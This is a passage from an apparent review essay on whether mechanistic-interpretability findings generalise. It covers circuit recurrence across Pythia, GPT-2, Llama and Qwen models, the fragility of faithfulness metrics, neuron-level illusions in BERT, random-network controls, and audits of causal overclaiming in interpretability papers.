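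Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed what both accounts had missed: the networks learn a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For one representation of S5, these vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. So the representations that Chughtai and colleagues saw and the discrete structure that Stander and colleagues saw in the neurons are both real. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, treat the episode as a warning, because two peer-reviewed papers contradicted each other and nobody could compare them properly until a third reconciled them.

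Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test. They turned their explanation into a program that inspects a network's weights and computes an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee never exceeds the true accuracy, but if the explanation is poor, the guarantee will be too low to be useful or the program will take as long as trying every input. For S5, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone produced no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete, or the guarantee may be far below the true accuracy. Because each network gets its own guarantee, the test shows which networks the explanation covers, which an average would not.

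### One circuit through training and at several sizes

Toy networks can't show whether a circuit recurs in language models, so Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in the Pythia family, whose developers released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model. They chose four simple tasks that researchers had already studied in other models: picking the right name, matching a pronoun to a name's gender, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used an automated method to search each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

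At every model size, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens, during or just before the models learned the task. Models of up to 12 billion parameters learned the tasks after roughly the same amount of text, and beyond a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning.

Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over and performance held steady. Another head in the same model, in layer 5, raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as a head in layer 11 took it on. A list of head numbers can therefore become outdated even within one model's training run.

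Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. For each step of the algorithm, they removed the heads responsible and compared the damage with the damage from removing every component that could feed into the same point. Each step's heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and the final step's for more than 70%. These shares stayed steady through training and were also high in the larger models.

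The models differed in some details. Pythia-160M didn't use duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did. Larger models also had larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. The heads that lower the score of repeated words make the answer worse in GPT-2 small but better in Pythia, where they mostly lower the score of the wrong name, which appears more often in the prompt. These heads perform the same operation in both models, but anyone who carried over the label "negative name mover" from GPT-2 small would have misjudged their effect in Pythia.

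This is good evidence that one algorithm recurs within one model family, but it has two limits. Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps in Pythia-160M and then measured the same steps in larger models, so they could easily have missed an extra route that only the larger models have. They also chose tasks that small models can do, and they expect harder tasks to allow more varied solutions.

### When heads form and where they end up

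Trott's own experiment separated timing from position by using sibling models. It covered the nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes, 36 models in all, each at 16 points in training. Trott ran ten stories of about 1,000 words through them and measured how much attention each head paid to the preceding token:

score of a head = average of A(i, i − 1) over every token i after the first

A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that a head at token i gives to the previous token. For each model, Trott then plotted how the highest score among its heads changed during training.

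The curves had a mean correlation of 0.99 between sibling models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In nearly every model, strong attention to the preceding token emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, this attention began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because every curve starts low, rises once and then levels off, so two curves could correlate strongly even if they rose at somewhat different times. Stronger evidence is that the rise began between about steps 500 and 2,000 in all four sizes, a very small part of the training run. The models were also trained on the same data, which Tigges and colleagues suggest as a reason different sizes learn the same things at similar times. Agreement within Pythia is therefore weak evidence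 about a family trained on other text. Trott also measured only where heads attend and did not test what they contribute to the output.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, they showed only a weak tendency to appear in the middle layers.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern when they studied how models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for attention heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

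If seeds split evenly between two layers, a team that studied one seed and then added another would have a 50% chance of finding that the layer varies. Adding three seeds instead of one would raise the chance to 87.5%. Since the smallest models run on a laptop, a reviewer who doubts a claim about layers can reasonably ask for this check, provided that versions of the model trained from other seeds exist.

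Rivière and Trott also compared the smallest model with one of 410 million parameters. A researcher who extrapolated from the small model would have underestimated how flexible such heads can be and overestimated how much any one of them matters. One of the small model's two main heads attended mostly to the immediately preceding word, so when the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to "of". Several heads in the larger model still attended to "friendly", and some also worked when the clue was a verb. Removing the selected heads damaged the small model's performance about 30 times as much as the larger model's. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so others may do overlapping work.

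### Neurons and internal coordinates

Some components smaller than a head also recur. *What, Where, and How* cites a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found "universal neurons" that appear in separate training runs of GPT-2. This is a stricter match than a shared algorithm, because individual neurons have to respond to the same things. But the finding doesn't imply that most neurons recur, and a circuit may depend on some that don't.

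The configurational axis has received less attention. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine seeds of Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler features. An autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than predicting the average every time would have.

McCann found that the siblings had learned matching features but represented them in rotated coordinates. After McCann used a single batch of activations to estimate the rotation and correct for it, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the second model as one trained on that model. The same correction allowed steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, to transfer between siblings.

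McCann is an independent researcher working alone, and the models are small, so the result needs repeating in larger ones. If it holds up, an author whose reviewers ask for a second model might copy a steering vector straight into a sibling model, see it fail or even have the opposite effect, and wrongly report that the finding doesn't generalise.

### Models from different families

Agreement is easiest to find between sibling models because they share almost everything. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) makes a harder comparison between three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of its 64 sub-networks per layer. For each of four tasks, Xu selected heads whose attention fitted a suspected role, removed them together, and compared the damage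 with the damage from removing random heads in the same layers.

On the name task, a different group of heads mattered most in each model.

| Model | Accuracy before removal | Most important group | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | Previous-token heads | 82 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | S-inhibition heads | 32 points |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | Name movers | 18 points |

No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main cause at a similar strength. Xu concludes that the method carries over between model families but the circuits don't.

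The conclusion about circuits may be too strong. Removing the name movers from Pythia 1B slightly improved its accuracy, which Xu takes as a sign that they don't cause the answer. But removing the name movers from GPT-2 small does little damage either, because backup heads replace them. Tigges and colleagues also found with path patching that name movers do matter in Pythia. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia 1B began to rank the wrong name above the right one, so these late heads evidently contribute to the answer. Previous-token heads, by contrast, support so many computations that removing them could ruin a task without showing how the model performs it.

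Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, against 99.3% in the original study. A gap that large suggests the prompts or the scoring differed. Such differences matter even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another. Xu's findings are therefore good evidence that one quick screening test gives different results in different model families, but weaker evidence that the families use different algorithms.

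Comparisons between transformers and other architectures are less common. In the group experiments, transformers and simpler networks appeared to use the same family of circuits but different numbers of representations. For language models, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 paper *Towards Universality* as evidence that transformers and Mamba have similar mechanisms, even though Mamba has no attention heads.

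### Carrying a circuit into a larger model

If mechanisms recur, a circuit from a small model should help researchers find its counterpart in a larger one. Shao and colleagues tested this directly, using models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and six tasks. Their method works as follows:

1. Score how important each attention head and MLP in the small model is for a task.
2. Multiply these scores by a learned matrix that converts them into scores for the components of the large model.
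3. Run the large model with its high-scoring components kept close to their normal activations and the others pushed towards activations from a corrupted prompt.
4. Adjust the matrix until the large model's output is close to normal with as few components as possible.

The matrix is trained using experiments on the large model, so not all the information comes from the small model. To test whether the matrix generalizes, Shao and colleagues also trained it on five tasks and applied it to the sixth. When they shuffled the small model's scores, results on most tasks fell sharply, which shows that the results depended on which components were important in the small model.

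They scored each predicted circuit by its faithfulness, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, and compared it with a circuit found directly in the large model. The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions, using the best training arrangement for each pair. The last column is a recalculation that subtracts the score of a random, untrained matrix from both circuits' scores, because even that matrix scores about 0.25.

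| From → to | Random | Transferred | Found directly | Recovery as reported | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
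| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The circuit transferred from Llama-3 1B to 3B matched the one found directly in the 3B model, but that directly found circuit was poor, scoring less than half as much as the one in the 8B model. In the other pairs, transfer recovered at most about a third of the possible improvement. In Qwen-2.5 it recovered very little, even between neighbouring sizes.

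The Qwen models may still use the same mechanism despite these numbers, because the method scores whole components and may fail if several heads in the large model split a job that one head does in the small model. But the numbers do show that even a shared algorithm may not save researchers much work, since they still have to find the components again. When Shao and colleagues tried the simple rule of matching layers by relative depth alone, it did no better than random on any of the six tasks.

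### Would one more model have caught the errors?

A component's function and the stage of training at which it forms recur across models more reliably than its position. Within Pythia, heads with the same roles form at similar stages of training, and the algorithm for the name task is recognisable in models of several sizes. Head numbers don't carry over between models at all, and the layer often changes from one seed to the next. Timing also varied in the group networks, where the simplest representation consistently came first but the order of the others differed between seeds.

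Testing an extra model is therefore most useful for catching claims that are too specific about location or too broad in scope. Training a model again from a second seed could show that a head's layer is arbitrary. Testing a Pythia model would have shown that heads which suppress repeated names don't always make the answer worse. A general claim based on the rhyme plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku would very probably have failed on a second model, since it failed on most of the open models.

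Adding models is much less effective against a mistaken explanation. Chughtai and colleagues studied dozens of networks, and the evidence from all those trained on S5 fitted two different algorithms. Stander and colleagues made progress by changing the networks in ways that should have different effects depending on which algorithm they used, and could have begun with just one network. Rivière and Trott inserted "sort of" into the prompt and discovered that a head was merely attending to the previous word, again without needing another model.

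Testing more models can introduce errors when the test is crude. If backup heads hide the importance of a group of heads in one model family but not in another, a survey will report different mechanisms when the models may differ only in how much they self-repair. Reviewers should ask for another model when they are unsure how far an explanation extends, but if they suspect the explanation is wrong, they should ask for an experiment that could distinguish it from a rival.

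## Tests of whether an explanation holds within the model studied

Researchers can often test an explanation against its rivals in the model they started with. They can change the prompts or the dataset, change how they remove components, or check whether a meaningless component or an untrained network would give the same result. Such tests have changed several well-known findings.

### A neuron with three meanings

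Researchers often try to work out what a neuron does by running thousands of sentences through the model and reading the ones that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be badly misleading. They studied BERT, an early Google language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers at its final layer, and treated each number as a neuron.

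In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked what a song meant. In Wikipedia, the most activating sentences described historical events, or perhaps just began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each dataset alone suggests a clear explanation of the neuron, but the three explanations are all different.

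Neuron 221 was typical. The team picked 25 neurons at random and showed two annotators ten sentences at a time, without saying whether they were the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random selections. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

The team also ranked sentences by random weighted sums of all 768 numbers, and both annotators found patterns for 27 of 33 such sums. So a striking pattern is no evidence that a neuron is dedicated to one concept, because random combinations of neurons produce such patterns just as often.

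Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the ten that score highest on any measure tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top ten sentences from Quora and from Wikipedia come from different regions. Some annotators also found patterns far more readily than others, which contributed to the illusion.

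Some meanings did hold across datasets. The team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four datasets, which is far more than chance would produce. BERT therefore has some directions with a consistent meaning, but reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

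The study thoroughly examined only the final layer of one model, but that is enough to show that the method can fail. Testing a second dataset exposed the problem at once, while a second model given the same Quora questions would probably have produced equally neat patterns.

### Retesting the name circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-studied circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In their test, the circuit's 26 attention heads recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. But the test kept or removed whole heads, so it didn't check whether information travels between them along the routes the explanation describes.

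*Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test, which ablates activations everywhere except along the paths that a hypothesis treats as important. Variengien, who helped discover the circuit, later applied this test to it, replacing all activations outside the proposed paths with those from a prompt that had the same template but random names.

The first version of the test let information pass through any MLP, since the original team had not studied the MLPs. The logit difference fell to 1.85, about 50% of the full model's. The second version kept little more than the direct connections between heads, and the logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the full model's.

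The results also varied greatly between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.13 in both versions. If they followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would assign the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on about a fifth of prompts in the first version and a third in the second. The full model does so on 0.7%. Variengien posted this quick check as an online comment, but it suggests that the proposed connections leave out much of what GPT-2 small does.

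Changing the prompts exposed a different weakness. The proposed algorithm outputs the name that doesn't repeat, so it gives no answer when both names repeat. Yet in the original team's experiment with such prompts, the model still ranked the right name above the other 76.6% of the time. In 2024 other researchers tested the circuit on several kinds of altered prompt and found that it kept working where the proposed algorithm should fail.

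A list of components can be largely right even if the account of what they do is wrong or incomplete. The original prompts couldn't reveal this, because the stated algorithm and the real one give the same answers on them, and running the same prompts through a second model wouldn't have revealed it either.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then varied the test of the name circuit.

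| Change to the original test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word, not just where the circuit says a head is inactive | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
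| Score each prompt separately, then average the scores | Much higher |

A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating connections at the specified words gives such a score, which is awkward because this test matches the proposed circuit best.

The last row depends on whether logit differences are averaged before or after scoring. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1, averaging the differences first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Scoring the prompts separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. When the full model's logit difference is close to zero, the score for that prompt can be very large, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands of percent. Even among the middle half of prompts, scores differed by up to 50 percentage points.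 These results support an ICLR reviewer's earlier objection to comparing averages.

The original team had run into a similar problem. In early experiments, they replaced each head's output with its average over prompts in which a name repeats. That average still indicated that some name was repeated, though not which one. Removing the heads that detect repetition therefore seemed to do little harm until the team switched to averages over sentences with three different names.

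There may be no single correct test of whether an explanation holds within a model. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, but replacing them with zeros breaks the model. The connection therefore looks irrelevant or essential depending on the type of replacement, or ablation. When the team matched the expected answer to the type of ablation, three automated search methods recovered it perfectly.

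The choice between ablating with zeros and ablating with averages also arises for the name circuit. Ablating with zeros tests for everything the model needs, including whatever indicates that a name should come next. Averages leave that information in place, so the test covers only the parts that determine which name the model picks. To interpret "87% faithful", a reader needs to know which method produced the figure.

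*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned requirements for a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. The synthetic circuits, for which the correct circuit was known, did well on the three strictest tests. Of the circuits discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed two of these tests, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one, and the others passed none. Circuits found in real models may still be useful approximations, but few meet the ideal definition.

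### Two circuits that fit equally well

If the evidence fits several explanations equally well, more evidence of the same kind won't single one out. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts each copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1:

A = X, B = X, output = A or B

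Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, and either can produce the right output alone. To test a candidate circuit, a researcher sets every part outside it to 0. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B are both perfectly faithful under this test, and they are equally small, so the researcher can't use size to choose between them. Both are also incomplete, because each leaves out one of the network's two working pathways. The researcher can detect this by setting one part to 0 in the full network and in the circuit that contains only that part. The network still works through the other part, but the circuit fails.

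| Experiment | Full network | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, force A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, force B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the full network in every row. The first two experiments alone would not have shown this, even if repeated on a hundred sibling networks with the same design.

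Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Searching the network for a chosen algorithm didn't help, since several algorithms matched the same network and each could match more than one part of it.

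Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so the study doesn't show how many competing explanations a typical language-model circuit has. But language models also contain redundant pathways, such as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, and researchers rarely know beforehand which components to remove together.

### Several circuits for one task

Even when a circuit is faithful on average, different prompts may rely on different parts of it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding, in Llama-3.1 8B. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to predict what one of the boxes contains.

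| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits perform poorly on each other's task, but a single circuit found using the mixed prompts does well on both. About 98% of its connections also appear in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who didn't know that the prompts were mixed could easily mistake this circuit for a single mechanism.

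The researchers then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models. For each of 136 pairs of variants, they tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on those prompts than the circuit found for that other variant, by more than noise could explain.

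| Task | Pairs | Both transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one of the severe failures, a circuit found in Qwen2.5 7B on prompts about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The totals mostly describe the box task, which supplied about three quarters of the pairs. In 129 of the 136 pairs, at least one circuit worked on both variants. A one-way transfer may mean only that the harder variant needs some extra components. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of different mechanisms.

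Differences in structure are much weaker evidence, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, and added a mixed set as a control. They ran an automated search three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

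The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences do not show that the models copy rare and common words differently. Connections found on one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same band produced different circuits that did the same job, so each search apparently found one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

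To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests can't rule out very small effects, or differences finer than whole heads and MLPs.

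Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even if the search selected only one of them. This shortcut would have hidden the result, because it raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and made them look more complete than they were.

The two studies agree where they overlap, since every pair of sequence-copying variants transferred both ways. They also show that two circuits with few connections in common may do the same job, so researchers should test each circuit on the other's prompts before claiming to have found two mechanisms.

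### One model, thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analyst's choices as well as the prompts. The preregistered study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the name task. The settings included the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

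A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and the next most common was that it came mainly from late layers.

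Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches were therefore finding something real, but two competent analysts could still identify different parts of the model.

Mahale presents this as a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues. Interchangeable circuits should succeed on the same prompts, but the agreement between these circuits was barely better than chance. This reply is weaker than it looks, because circuits that can't do the task reveal little about those that can. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between two names would achieve. Agreement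 was also low among larger, more accurate circuits, but that result depends on which few prompts each one gets wrong.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than Mahale suggests. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words. In Mahale's study, changing which prompts the analysis sampled made almost no difference, while the choice of success measure mattered most. Mahale's figures cover one model and one task, so they don't show how unstable circuit analysis is in general.

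### Neurons that matter but carry no answer

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When its researchers removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much a demonstration like this proves. The study used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, so Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

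In the first study, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons cut the lead by 24% on ten new questions. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately also added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them all together. By the usual standards, Yavuz had found a group of neurons with a causal effect that generalised well.

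Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, and the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was. The model needed that roughly constant signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris or any other city. The group probably generalised so well because it wasn't specific to any question.

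The second study used two-step riddles, as in the Goodfire example, and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the answer to that step in 28 of 32 cases. Copying random neurons never had this effect, and the selected neurons had little effect on other riddles, so these groups of neurons were much more specific.

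Changing a model's answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* riddle, four were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower. A successful intervention therefore shows that one group of neurons is sufficient to change the answer, but another group may work just as well.

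These are pilot-sized results. Yavuz tested at most 11 riddles per model, looked for alternatives only among the 12 selected neurons, and did not test Goodfire's 18.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a similar gap for attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen, removing a set of five heads damaged arithmetic with clock times. A probe could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results look like strong evidence that the head specifies which operation the model should perform.

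To test whether the head carried an instruction to add, Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But using the head's activation from a different subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general context rather than an instruction to add.

The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with at least one from each of the three models, and none showed a clean transfer of the operation. If Quirke had used only the weaker tests, the extra models would have given false reassurance. The transfer test recovered known signals in other settings, but it could still have missed some signals that attention heads carry.

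### Comparing a trained network with a random one

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even circuit searches can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain activity related to human emotions because it tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance.

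It proposes running the whole analysis again on random versions of the network. If the explanation of the trained network is no better than those of the random ones, it says nothing about what the network learned. The significance test is simple:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + all random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

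*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes with probes on random networks, using 100 random networks for each of three tasks. Probes at every layer of BERT were much better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but they weren't significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, probes on BERT beat those on random networks only in the middle layers.

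The other layers may still contain the information. A word's identity already reveals a lot about its part of speech, and that information survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing measures everything the probe can read, so measuring only what training added requires comparing it with a random network.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The model's initial word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. This comparison with random layers supports the claim that the model builds a representation of location, but shows that much of the probe's success comes from the word vectors.

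The experiments cover only probes and two fairly small models. The control can't solve non-identifiability, because several explanations can still fit a trained network that beats every random one. It also can't replace Yavuz's test of whether a component carries information about a particular question.

### Choosing between a control and a second model

A test is more informative when the explanation and its rival predict more different results. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a group of neurons carries the answer and that it only supplies a constant signal. Suppose also that the group would beat random neurons in 95% of models if it carries the answer, and in 90% if it only supplies a constant signal. Seeing this result again in a second model would raise the reader's confidence in the first explanation from 50% to 51%. Ten more models would raise it to only 64%, even if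 they were independent. Now suppose that replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions changes the answer 90% of the time if the neurons carry it, and 10% of the time if they don't. Seeing the answer change once would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 90%.

The better control often takes less work as well. Yavuz's replacement test uses the same model, neurons and questions as the original experiment, so a team could run it during a rebuttal. It makes sense to run the control first, because if the explanation fails in the original model, there is no established mechanism to look for in another.

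Controls within one model can't show how common a mechanism is, and this limit applies to the critics' findings as much as to the studies they criticise. Experiments on GPT-2 small are enough to prove that a faithfulness score can depend heavily on the method, but not that most circuits in most models are equally sensitive. Mahale has therefore registered a plan to repeat part of the analysis on Pythia-160M.

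Studying a second model can also show that an accurate impression of the first does not generalize. Among the riddles whose answers Yavuz's interventions flipped, separate groups of neurons could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen and 7 of 8 in Gemma. A team that had studied only Qwen might have concluded that such alternatives are uncommon. The difference may partly reflect how confident each model was, and comparing them on equally difficult questions could test this.

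Sometimes the best control is a second network. The random versions of BERT show what a probe can find in a network that has learned nothing from training. The transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules show whether their tests can detect two mechanisms when both are present. In each case, the researchers knew something about the right answer in advance. A reviewer who asks for another model could ask for one like these instead of a popular model that the paper left out.

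## Audits of published claims and attempts to repeat them

Reviewers who ask for more models often suspect that the authors claim more than they have shown. In 2026 two teams searched published interpretability papers for overclaiming by asking whether the experiments could support the authors' causal language. Neither team counted how many models each paper had studied.

### Three rungs of causal evidence

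"Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise" (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. The paper's running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request.

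| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict whether the model will refuse? | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the model uses that information |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often it refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether other mechanisms exist, and whether the result holds for new attacks |
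| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have produced a refusal on that prompt | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

Writing h for the activations and y for refusal, the two lower rungs correspond to different inequalities:

association: p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

intervention: p(y | do(h := h′)) ≠ p(y)

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the activations to a chosen value h′ instead of just observing them. Suppose one part of a model detects swearing, another detects threats, and only the threat detector causes refusals. If threatening prompts usually contain swearing, the swearing activations will predict refusal well, but setting them to zero won't change whether the model refuses.

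Joshi and colleagues argue that patching rarely supports counterfactual claims, because these also require a model of what else to hold fixed. This seems too strict for raw activations, since a researcher can rerun exactly the same prompt with one activation changed. Their argument is stronger for concepts such as honesty, because nobody knows exactly which activations make them up.

### How often the wording goes too far

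The audit by Joshi and colleagues covered 186 claims in 50 papers, so its percentages describe claims, not papers. Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, extracted the claims and placed each one on the ladder twice, once for the method and once for the wording:

gap = rung of the wording − rung of the method (or 0 if this is negative)

If a team trains a probe (rung 1) and writes that the model "encodes" grammar (rung 3), the gap is 2. If a team uses patching (rung 2) and writes that it found "the circuit" (rung 3), the gap is 1.

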